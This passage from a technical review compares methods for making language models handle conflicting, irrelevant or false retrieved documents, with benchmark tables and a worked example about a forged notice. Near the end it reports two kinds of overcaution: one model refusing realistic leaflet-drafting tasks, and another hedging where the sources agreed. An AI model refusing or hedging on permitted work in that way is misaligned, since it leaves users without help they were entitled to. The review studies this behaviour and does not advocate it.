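| ACD | 8 | −36 | +10 | −3 | −5 | +17 | −6 | −2 |

The rows cover different models, so a difference of a few points between two techniques means little.

PH3 +context makes the most extreme trade-off between conflicting and irrelevant contexts. On CounterFact, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's BCU from 36.0 to 96.3 on conflicting sentences but cut it from 79.0 to 16.7 on irrelevant ones. On NQ, the same model's BCU barely changed, falling from 65.6 to 63.6 on conflicting passages and staying at 25.3 on irrelevant ones.

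ACD has the opposite effect. It raised Qwen2.5 32B's score from 39.7 to 57.6 on irrelevant NQ paragraphs but lowered it from 66.7 to 56.1 on conflicting passages. On conflicting CounterFact sentences, the model's score fell from 77.6 to 2.3, as expected from ACD's formula.

The checking calls brought the largest gain on irrelevant NQ paragraphs, where all six models improved. All six did worse on gold and conflicting NQ passages.

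Fine-tuning can improve performance on all three kinds of context. On NQ, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 71.7 to 76.7 on gold passages, from 65.6 to 68.8 on conflicting ones and from 25.3 to 41.7 on irrelevant ones. The model's total rose from 54.2 to 62.4, slightly above the unmodified 32B model's 61.2. Fine-tuning raised the NQ total of all five base models but lowered that of all three instruction-tuned models by 2 to 7 points, perhaps because the new training undid some of what they had learned from instruction tuning. Fine-tuning also did badly on conflicting DRUID items, where the desired output is usually None. Qwen2.5 7B's score there fell from 23.6 to 1.8, probably because the training mixture has no separate category for insufficient evidence.

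COIECD's averages are close to zero because it weakened the context's influence on some models and strengthened it on others. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the team's search selected λ = 1 and α = 0.5, which gives every token a weight w of 0.5 and so halves the document's influence. BCU fell from 53.1 to 1.2 on conflicting CounterFact sentences and rose from 22.4 to 45.8 on irrelevant NQ paragraphs. For Qwen2.5 32B, the search selected λ = 0.5 and α = 1, and COIECD favoured the context, as its designers intended. BCU on CounterFact rose from 77.6 to 96.5 for conflicting sentences and fell from 77.2 to 58.5 for irrelevant ones.

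PH3 +memory produced the worst single result. On DRUID, it lowered Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score on gold evidence from 87.8 to 3.1 and raised its score on conflicting evidence from 57.1 to 81.4. The model had apparently started to answer None to nearly everything.

### Why the gains shrink on realistic text

Tuned prompts, fine-tuning and PH3 +context each add 20 points or more on conflicting CounterFact sentences but almost nothing on conflicting NQ passages. This is partly because CounterFact's default prompt is bare, and partly because memory causes far fewer of the errors on NQ.

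The gap between a model's scores on gold and conflicting contexts roughly measures how much its memory interferes with using the context. Both kinds of context state an answer, but only the conflicting kind always contradicts the model's memory. Averaged over the 11 unmodified models, the gap is 53 points on CounterFact and 13 on NQ. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gaps are 61 and 6 points. The large gap on CounterFact left room for PH3 +context to gain 60 points there.

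The measure is imperfect. A gold passage also contradicts memory when the memory is wrong, which makes the NQ gap too small, and about a tenth of the altered NQ passages are flawed, which makes it too large. Still, the unmodified models missed the answer on 31% of gold NQ items. Such errors can come from misreading a long passage or starting the answer with an unexpected token, and changing how much a model relies on context or memory fixes neither problem. Scores tended to be lower on longer NQ passages, although the rank correlation was only about −0.2.

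On DRUID's conflicting items, which mostly call for abstaining, the choice of model mattered more than the technique. The three base versions of Qwen2.5 scored 11.6, 23.6 and 19.8, from smallest to largest, and the instruction-tuned versions scored 70.3, 57.1 and 43.2. No technique raised a base model's score by as much as instruction tuning did. But on gold evidence, the instruction-tuned version of the smallest model scored only 47.3, compared with 84.7 for the base version.

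### Why a fixed push has a price

Contrastive decoding shows the trade-off most clearly, because a single weight w controls how far the document moves the answer. Let a be the log-odds of the document's answer against the memory answer when the model sees only the question, and b the same log-odds when it also sees the document. At weight w, the log-odds are

(1 − w) a + w b

As *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* points out, the preferred answer flips at one particular weight:

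w* = a / (a − b)

The weight w has to be above w* when the document is relevant and the model should follow it, and below w* when the document is irrelevant and the model should keep its answer from memory. In the earlier worked example, w* was 0.86 for the news report and 1.6 for the fisheries article, so ordinary decoding, with w = 1, got both right. Suppose instead that the report is a single line, with w* = 1.3, and the irrelevant page is more distracting, with w* = 0.8. No fixed weight gets both right, because w would have to be above 1.3 for the report and below 0.8 for the page.

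Real test sets contain many such pairs. The same paper tested a range of weights on Llama 3 8B, using true documents that correct a false memory and false documents that contradict a true one. Raising w from 0 to 0.75 increased accuracy from 2% to 71% with the true documents but reduced it from 92% to 18% with the false ones. The false documents are misleading rather than irrelevant, but the same arithmetic applies. Head removal and steering vectors have no such simple formula, but a fixed setting causes the same problem.

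Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a related result about averages, for contexts that are right or wrong. It carries over to relevant and irrelevant ones. If q is the share of irrelevant pages, a fixed procedure scores

S(q) = (1 − q) · S_relevant + q · S_irrelevant

which is a straight line in q. Take Qwen2.5 32B on NQ, with the conflicting passages as the relevant ones. The unmodified model scores 66.7 − 27.0q and ACD scores 56.1 + 1.5q, so ACD is better once more than 37% of the pages are irrelevant. The best procedure for each q traces a convex curve that lies on or above every such line. A procedure that is ideal for one mix will therefore usually fall short on another.

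A technique that first detects the kind of document can treat each kind differently, so improving results on one kind need not worsen them on another. CUB found this on CounterFact, where the checking calls raised GPT-4.1 from 25.7 to 63.4 on conflicting sentences and from 96.0 to 100 on irrelevant ones. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct also improved on both. On NQ, where the relevance judge makes many more mistakes, GPT-4.1 gained 23.8 points on irrelevant paragraphs but lost 8.5 on conflicting passages. The size of any loss therefore depends on how accurate the detector is. Fine-tuning on mixed contexts may work similarly, by teaching the model to tell the kinds of context apart internally.

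*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* proposes adaptive regime routing (ARR), a detector that needs less compute because it uses only token probabilities. ARR sets w to 1 plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence if the model's top token is more probable with the document than without it, and to 1 minus the divergence otherwise. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 75.0% with the true documents and from 4.5% to 33.3% with the false ones. Qwen2.5 7B gained 15 points on the false documents but lost 4 on the true ones, and its accuracy on ordinary NQ passages fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

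ARR also has ACD's weakness. In the worked example, the news report lowers the top token's probability from 95% to 62%, so ARR treats the report as unreliable and sets w to 0.70. Malabo keeps a probability of about 63%, so the model gives this outdated answer.

### The frontier with the commercial models included

Hagström and colleagues summarize the trade-off with a Pareto frontier. They score each pair of a model and a technique on faithfulness, which is the mean BCU on gold and conflicting contexts, and on robustness, which is the BCU on irrelevant contexts. A pair is on the frontier if no other pair is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

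The published frontier omits Command A, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, although the paper lists their exact scores. With those three models included, the frontier looks like this:

| Dataset | Model and technique | Faithfulness | Robustness | On the published frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5 32B, tuned prompt | 100.0 | 80.7 | Yes |
| CounterFact | Pythia 6.9B, tuned prompt | 99.8 | 86.1 | Yes |
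| CounterFact | GPT-4.1, tuned prompt | 97.8 | 94.0 | No |
| CounterFact | GPT-4.1, checking calls | 81.6 | 100.0 | No |
| NQ | Qwen2.5 32B, fine-tuning | 74.2 | 46.3 | Yes |
| NQ | GPT-4.1, unmodified | 69.2 | 52.2 | No |
| NQ | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, ACD | 67.7 | 57.4 | Yes |
| NQ | Qwen2.5 32B, ACD | 65.9 | 57.6 | Yes |
| NQ | GPT-4.1, checking calls | 63.9 | 76.0 | No |
| DRUID | Command A, tuned prompt | 79.0 | 70.6 | No |
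| DRUID | Command A, unmodified | 76.6 | 76.5 | No |
| DRUID | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, checking calls | 74.3 | 94.1 | Yes |
| DRUID | GPT-4.1 mini, checking calls | 72.3 | 100.0 | No |

On CounterFact, the trade-off nearly disappears. On the published frontier, raising robustness from 86.1 to 91.5 meant lowering faithfulness from 99.8 to 78.3. GPT-4.1 with a tuned prompt scores 97.8 and 94.0, which removes four of the six published pairs from the frontier. Hagström and colleagues conclude that no existing technique copes with both relevant and irrelevant contexts. Their own scores contradict that on CounterFact, though it is the least realistic of the three datasets.

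The conclusion holds less strongly on NQ. On the published frontier, raising robustness from 46.3 to 73.3 lowered faithfulness by 15.1 points. With GPT-4.1, raising robustness to 76.0 lowers faithfulness by 10.4 points. That 76.0 may be closer to the ceiling than it looks, because some of the "irrelevant" paragraphs may contain the answer. GPT-4.1 is also on this frontier without any technique, so a stronger model can be an alternative to a technique.

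Most developers have already chosen a model, and then a frontier drawn across 11 of them is of limited use. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is one of two models on which the team ran all seven techniques. Its BCU scores on NQ were:

| Technique | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| Tuned prompt | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 |
| Separate checking calls | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 |
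| Fine-tuning | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 |
| PH3 +context | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 |
| PH3 +memory | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| COIECD | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 |
| ACD | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 |

ACD looks like a good trade-off here. It adds 13.6 points on irrelevant paragraphs, loses 2.9 on conflicting passages and does not change the score on gold passages. The checking calls add three times as much on irrelevant paragraphs but lose far more on relevant passages. Fine-tuning is a poor choice for this model, since the checking calls match it on conflicting passages and score clearly higher on gold passages and irrelevant paragraphs. The tuned prompt and both modes of PH3 have little effect.

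### How far to trust these scores

The robustness scores on DRUID are too imprecise to support a ranking. A score of 94.1 means 16 right answers out of 17, and 100 means all 17, so the last two DRUID rows of the frontier differ by one item. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 17 runs from about 73% to 99%. NQ scores are much more reliable because NQ has roughly 1,650 items of each kind, but even there Qwen2.5 32B with ACD is on the frontier only because of about four paragraphs.

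CUB also gives the model one short document per question, while a search usually returns several. Hagström and colleagues used only one partly because many of the techniques cannot yet handle more. The datasets are all in English and contain no facts that changed over time. The newest models tested are Command A and GPT-4.1, from March and April 2025, both now well out of date. They left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to keep the benchmark compatible with the techniques.

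Several comparisons from 2026 partly fill these gaps. Pham Van and Tran tested methods from four families on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept each question fixed, changed only the facts in the prompt, and scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. No method did well with both right and wrong facts. On Qwen, methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 with right facts and −57 to −74 with wrong ones.

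CAD, AdaCAD, CK-PLUG and TCR scored between 11.4 and 17.0 overall on Llama, while a plain prompt scored 27.5. Only a quarter of the contexts in this test were intact, which puts methods that favour the context at a disadvantage. Still, the test is a useful check on TCR, which *Seeing through the Conflict* had compared with six published methods on its own datasets.

Pham Van and Tran's system did better, scoring 45.3 on Qwen against 29.4 for the best competing method. The model writes out information from its parametric memory before it answers, and the user supplies an estimate of how often the context is right. On housing law questions, which Qwen mostly got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for a plain prompt.

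The main evidence on reasoning models comes from *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven of them problems from 11 tests and added one of three kinds of unhelpful text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with an irrelevant document, 62.5 with an irrelevant chat history, and 48.0 with a passage that resembled the question but did not help to answer it. Extra reasoning did not prevent the decline. The models wrote more and were less accurate when the added text resembled the question more closely.

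Lee and colleagues then tried several remedies on three open models. With the passages that resembled the question, the averages were:

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.6 | 6.3 |
| Prompt | 25.0 | 42.2 | 14.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 31.5 | 42.3 | 23.4 |
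| The same, with a reward for finding the useful text | 33.4 | 44.4 | 25.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning hurt both Qwen models badly, which Lee and colleagues attribute to forgetting. This is consistent with CUB's finding that fine-tuning lowered NQ scores for instruction-tuned models. The method in the last row scored best in every column, but its gain for the 30-billion-parameter model is under 3 points. For Qwen3-4B with irrelevant documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 for this method, but the harmonic mean of the 11 listed scores is 44.7, so the improvement over no remedy is about 25%, not the 55% claimed.

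Reasoning seems to help when sources disagree. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested 12 models and found that those with reasoning beat ordinary instruction-tuned ones in most kinds of conflict. However, false text misled them more than false knowledge graph entries did.

Checks can still hurt performance on newer models, as they did on gold passages in CUB. *FutureBench* prompted GPT-5.1 to check a passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain. The prompt cut accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained.

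Head removal and steering remain the least tested techniques on current models. Lou and colleagues compared both with other methods, but only on older models without reasoning and only with conflicting passages, so their ranking doesn't measure how much each method hurts performance when passages are irrelevant.

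## When the context is relevant but false

The forged notice that names Bata passes a relevance check because it is on topic. Any technique that makes a model more faithful to its context also makes it follow the notice more closely. Resisting a false document requires some estimate of whether the document is true.

False documents also mislead models more often than inapplicable ones. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions that each had answered correctly without context. The models gave a prepared wrong answer 29.3% of the time when the added text was true but did not apply to the question, and 75.4% of the time when it applied but was false.

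### Who should judge the documents

One position is that the model should follow the documents it receives, and that whoever supplies them should be responsible for their quality. This makes the system predictable. If an answer is wrong, someone can find the faulty page and correct or remove it, whereas nobody can look up which facts are stored in a model's parameters or when they were added. The supplier may also have information that the model cannot have, such as who signed a lease. A model that overrides documents will also sometimes override the ones its developer added to correct it.

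The opposing position is that the model should weigh each document against what it knows. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call this situated faithfulness and define it as answering correctly whether the context is right or wrong. A search assistant draws on unvetted web pages, and a user who asks for a drug's maximum dose wants the correct figure even if the page has a typing error. The weakness of this position is that the model's memory may be wrong when the document is right.

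Knowing what a document is for resolves much of the disagreement about whether a model should follow it. A lease determines the notice period, so a contract assistant has nothing better to check it against. A news report is only evidence about where a capital is, and other evidence can outweigh it. The hard cases are documents that are only evidence, on subjects where the model's knowledge may be out of date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls the question of when context should override memory underexplored.

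### How often models accept false documents

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested both directions of the conflict. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. Then they altered the answer by varying amounts. Numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and names from a slight misspelling to an absurd invention. The table shows how often each model followed the document when only one of the two sources was right:

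| Model | False document, correct memory | True document, wrong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o are long out of date, but their results still show that a model can resist more false documents without using many fewer true ones. Both followed true documents about 90% of the time, but Claude accepted only half as many false ones as GPT-4o.

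Models rejected large errors more often than small ones. From memory, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, when the reference figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg and rejected one that gave 300 mg. Rejecting implausible values helps catch misprints, but a careful forger will choose a believable number, and a model may also reject accurate news that was not in its training data.

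The second influence was the model's confidence in its own answer, measured as that answer's probability without the document. For each increase of 10 percentage points in confidence, the rate at which the model adopted the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Wu and colleagues altered the documents with a program or a language model. Huang and colleagues also collected people's mistakes from Reddit posts and turned them into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of these questions correctly without the post and 12.5% with it, so ordinary human errors are enough to mislead a model.

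### Newer models and the instruction to verify

*FutureBench* has the most useful recent figures, because it separates events from before and after the models' training data ends. For each of 3,629 questions about news events, a language model wrote a true passage, a false one and one without the answer. The Baseline prompt allowed the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to settle conflicts by giving the answer it believed correct. Verify is the prompt that made GPT-5.1 abstain on many true passages, by asking it to check the passage before answering from it. The table gives the percentage of false passages whose answer each model adopted:

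| Model | Earlier events, Baseline | Earlier events, Verify | Later events, Baseline | Later events, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 |

On questions about earlier events, asking models to verify the context made every model easier to mislead. Models judge a well-written false passage to be reliable, and the prompt then makes them answer from it. o4-mini, a reasoning model, switched to the false answer on 976 questions and away from it on only six. Most of the new errors replaced answers that were correct under Baseline.

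A different prompt warned the model about misleading passages and told it to give priority to its own knowledge. This restored 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers lost under Verify, and changed accuracy on true passages by less than a point. Telling the model which source to prefer in a conflict therefore matters more than asking it to be careful.

Any such prompt is limited by what the model knows, as the later events show. Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 accepted 92.0% of the false passages about these events, more than twice its rate on earlier events, because it rarely had an answer of its own. Jeripity Venkata found a similar but weaker effect with obscure facts. When instructed to use its own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still adopted the false sentence for 11.8% of the least-viewed subjects, but for none of the most-viewed.

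Smaller models resist false context poorly, even on facts they know. According to *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of NQ-Swap questions correctly from memory. Its accuracy fell to 42.0% when the prompt included the altered passage, despite an instruction to be sceptical of the context and put the correct answer first.

*IRB* (2026), a benchmark built from retrieved documents, found that reasoning models handled noisy retrieval better than other models. But every model produced less reasoning when given documents, which may leave less opportunity to detect a false one.

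### When following the document pays

A short calculation shows which default is better. Let f be the share of relevant documents that are false, and a the share of questions that the model answers correctly from memory. Suppose that the two kinds of error are independent and that wrong answers never coincide. The document and the model then disagree in three situations:

- The document is right and memory is wrong: (1 − f)(1 − a)
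- The document is wrong and memory is right: f · a
- Both are wrong, in different ways: f(1 − a)

Following the document wins if the first quantity exceeds the second. The term f · a cancels, which leaves

f < 1 − a

If memory is right 80% of the time, following is better as long as fewer than 20% of the documents are false. The next table applies this to 1,000 questions in four invented situations:

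| Situation | Memory correct (a) | Documents false (f) | Disputed questions | Document right | Memory right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts, poor sources | 95% | 10% | 145 | 45 | 95 |
| Well-known facts, good sources | 95% | 2% | 69 | 49 | 19 |
| Mixed facts, poor sources | 80% | 10% | 280 | 180 | 80 |
| Facts that have recently changed | 10% | 30% | 930 | 630 | 30 |

In the third row, the model's memory is right on 80% of all questions but on only 80 of the 280 disputed ones, or 29%. Disputes occur mostly where memory is wrong, because a correct memory agrees with every true document. A developer who judges the model's memory by its overall accuracy will therefore trust it too much. Accuracy on the disputed questions is the relevant measure, and following the document is better whenever the document is right on more of them than memory is.

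Some errors may also do more harm than others. Suppose that in every dispute either the document or the model's memory is right, and that acting on a false document does four times as much harm as ignoring a true one. Following the documents then does less harm than ignoring them only if fewer than 1 in 5 of the disputed documents are false.

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan et al., 2024) measured these quantities with real Google results, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten retrieved passages for each of about 1,000 questions. In 19.2% of cases, the answers with and without the passages differed and one of them was right. Of these, the answer from memory was right in 47.4% and the answer with the passages in 52.6%. Following the search results should therefore raise accuracy by 0.192 × (52.6 − 47.4), or 1.0 point, and it did rise from 54.5% to 55.5%.

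When the sources are this evenly matched, a method that chooses well case by case could do much better than either default. A method that picks the right side in 80% of disputes improves on Google's 52.6%, but on a curated collection whose documents are right in 90% of disputes, it would be less accurate than always trusting the documents.

The independence assumption fails in two important situations. First, an attacker aims false documents at particular questions, so the average share of false documents is a poor estimate of the share for those questions. Second, old web pages contain the same outdated information as the model. If a search returns only the 2019 guidebook, the guidebook and the model agree on Malabo, so none of the methods below can detect a conflict.

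### Choosing by confidence

The cheapest way to decide case by case is to let the model answer once without the document and once with it, then keep the answer in which it is more confident. Wu and colleagues measure confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens:

c = (1/T) Σ_t p(y_t)

Answers copied from a document nearly always have a high probability, which tilts this comparison towards the document. In a second version, Wu and colleagues therefore replace each value with its percentile among answers of the same kind. Their test contained equally many cases of each type, and the published error rates are shares of the whole. Doubling them gives GPT-4o's rate for each type:

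| Answer chosen | Adopted a false document, memory right | Kept a false memory, document right |
|---|---|---|
| Always the answer with the document | 60.8% | 4.2% |
| The one with the higher probability | 38.8% | 8.6% |
| The one with the higher percentile | 21.4% | 17.0% |

With the percentile version, the model follows false context over correct memory 39.4 percentage points less often, but keeps a wrong answer from memory over correct context 12.8 points more often. Counting only these errors, the method is worthwhile if memory is right in more than about a quarter of the cases where memory and context disagree. In Llama 3, it raised the second error from 4.2% to 37.6%, and memory would have to be right in about half of those cases.

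A model's confidence after reading a passage is a particularly poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading misleading passages. Of these answers, 59.6% contained the false name planted in the passage, and only 4.3% gave the correct answer from memory. The false passages also made the models more confident.

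Huang and colleagues compared rules of this kind with letting the model reason about the conflict itself. They paired every question with one true and one false context and averaged the accuracy on the two, which amounts to assuming that half of all documents are false. The simplest rule kept the memory answer if its probability exceeded a threshold and otherwise used the document's. In the "implicit" version of reasoning, the prompt warned that the context might be wrong and asked only for an answer. In the "explicit" version, the model wrote out both candidate answers and compared the grounds for each. GPT-4o mini scored as follows on TriviaQA and on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time:

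| Method | TriviaQA, true context | TriviaQA, false context | FreshQA, true context | FreshQA, false context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.0 | 12.3 | 96.3 | 2.3 |
| Threshold on memory's probability | 89.6 | 77.0 | 83.6 | 38.3 |
| Implicit reasoning | 96.3 | 48.0 | 93.7 | 26.3 |
| Explicit reasoning | 92.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 47.0 |

The warning alone barely lowered scores on true contexts. Explicit reasoning helped the model resist far more false contexts, but it lowered scores on true ones by an amount that depended on the questions. On TriviaQA, it lost 3.7 points with true contexts and gained 59.0 with false ones, so it improves the overall score once about 6% of the documents are false. On FreshQA, where the model knew fewer answers, it lost 13.6 points and gained 44.7, which raises that threshold to about 23%.

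Llama 3 8B reasoned less well. In one example, it correctly recalled that Richard Daley had been mayor of Chicago for 21 years, then accepted a document that put him in Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues had the model write an argument for each side of such conflicts and trained it with DPO to prefer the argument that led to the correct answer. This raised its overall score from 53.5 to 62.4. Like *Knowledgeable-R1*, the trained model may still reject a true report of a recent change.

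Confidence rules are unreliable when the model's memory is outdated, because probability reflects how firmly training established a fact, not whether it is still true. In the first section's example, the model gives Malabo 88% without a document and Ciudad de la Paz 95% with the news report. A rule that keeps the memory answer whenever its probability exceeds 50% would choose Malabo. The plain comparison chooses Ciudad de la Paz, but it would also choose Bata if the forged notice had the same effect on the probabilities. The percentile version could choose Malabo, because 88% is high for an answer from memory and 95% may be ordinary for one copied from a document.

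### Recalling first, then reconciling

Astute RAG turns the model's memory into one more document. It works in three steps:

1. **Recall.** Before it sees the search results, the model writes a short passage with what it knows about the question, or declares that it has nothing reliable to add.
2. **Consolidate.** The model receives this passage and the retrieved ones, each labelled by origin. It groups those that agree, separates those that conflict and sets aside the irrelevant ones.
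3. **Decide.** It proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable, considering the sources, how many of them agree and how thorough they are.

The last two steps fit into a single call, so each question takes two calls. Wang and colleagues report that the method uses less than 5% more tokens than ordinary RAG, because the ten retrieved passages make up most of the prompt.

Astute RAG raised Claude's accuracy from 55.5% to 61.7%. About 5 of the 6 points gained came from the disputed cases, where it picked the right side about 80% of the time. When every retrieved passage was unhelpful, Astute RAG did almost as well as the model without retrieval, while ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below it.

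A model can still answer correctly when the passage it recalls is wrong. Asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, a model recalled Zachary Levi, and one retrieved page supported that. Four other pages named Jason Lee, and the model chose him. This method relies on agreement between sources, so it fails when most of them are out of date. If a search on Equatorial Guinea's capital returns six old pages and one report of the decree, the model's recalled passage becomes a seventh source for Malabo. In one test, removing the labels that show where each passage came from lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the labels alone are unlikely to prevent this error.

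### Checking documents against each other

Retrieving several documents provides evidence that does not depend on the model's memory. In *ClashEval*, adding four similar documents to the false one lowered GPT-4o's rate of adopting the false answer from 58.2% to 38.3%. Its use of a true document fell much less, from 90.3% to 86.8%. The tradeoff was worse for Claude Opus, whose adoption of false answers fell by 5 points and use of true ones by 12.

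Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, made an early attempt to detect altered passages. They swapped names in some retrieved passages, as Longpre and colleagues had, and trained a small network attached to a T5-based reader to label each passage as original or altered. When a quarter of the passages were altered, the network found 65% of the altered ones, and 96% of the passages it flagged were altered. GPT-3.5, prompted to do the same task, found 51%, and two thirds of the passages it flagged were original.

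Giving GPT-3.5 the trained detector's labels raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 41.6%. When 35% of the passages were altered, the labels raised its accuracy from 24.2% to 28.6%, but turning retrieval off worked better, giving 36.8%.

The detector's task was easy because swapping a name leaves the surrounding details unchanged. Hong and colleagues recognized this and had GPT-4 write more convincing false passages for MacNoise, which later steering studies used. A detector that draws on the model's stored knowledge may also flag a true report of a recent change as altered.

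Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, start instead from why the documents disagree. Expert annotators sorted the search results for 458 questions into five types, each with its own appropriate response:

| Type | Appropriate response | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | A direct answer | 161 |
| Complementary information | One answer that combines the parts | 115 |
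| Conflicting opinions or research | A neutral account of the disagreement | 115 |
| Outdated information | The most recent answer | 62 |
| Misinformation | The answer from reliable sources | 5 |

Cattan and colleagues chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so their counts don't show how often conflicts occur naturally. They still found only five cases of misinformation, which they attribute to search engines filtering out poor pages. In ordinary search, outdated pages are probably a bigger problem than forged ones.

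Their procedure first asks the model for the type of conflict and then for an answer suited to that type. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces the prompt for the first step, which defines the categories, illustrates them with sample queries and tells the model to choose exactly one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five models tested, chose the correct type 65.3% of the time. Across six model configurations, the two-step procedure raised the share of appropriate responses by 9 points on average, and giving the model the correct type raised it by 24 points.

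Nearly all the benefit was in how models presented disagreements. The thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to conflicting opinions 73.3% of the time, up from 36.2%. On outdated information and misinformation, where the model has to pick the true answer, its rate rose from 74.2% to 75.8%, a difference of one question.

Comparing sources is still the most promising approach when a model's memory is outdated, because publication dates let the model choose the report of the decree over both the guidebook and its own memory. But this only works if the pages are dated, and a forged notice can be given a later date. It can also use authoritative wording, which Shih and colleagues found to sway models. Agreement between sites is weak evidence when they have copied the same source, and a search that returns only one document gives the model nothing to compare it with.

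### Reporting the disagreement

A model that cannot determine whether the context or its memory is right can still tell the user that they conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, do so unprompted. It used questions in health, economics and psychology that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Each model then received a document supporting a plausible wrong answer, and gave a short justification with its choice. Across this test and two older benchmarks, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict.

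The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without any sign that it detected a problem. Gemini and the two open models also often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but not in their justification. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. This does not prove that mentioning it helps, since a model may do both when the fact is strongly encoded in its parametric memory.

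Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the false document. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the others when the stakes were high. GPT-5.4 usually completed the task, and it corrected the false claim more often than the other models that complied. A correction is more useful than a refusal if the model is right, but if the model's knowledge is out of date, the correction adds an outdated claim to a leaflet that would otherwise have been correct.

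A model can disclose a conflict only if it detects one, so disclosure fails on subjects its parametric memory doesn't cover. Models can also hedge unnecessarily. Cattan and colleagues found that Gemini often hedged on questions where the sources agreed or where one was just newer. A developer can reduce both problems by asking the model to list, in a separate field, any contradiction between the document and its own answer, along with the date of each source.

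This approach loses the least when the model's memory is outdated. A general assistant that has read the news report could reply, "Ciudad de la Paz, according to a report from January 2026. My training data has Malabo." If it had read the forged notice instead, it would answer Bata in the same format, but the second sentence would give the user a reason to check.
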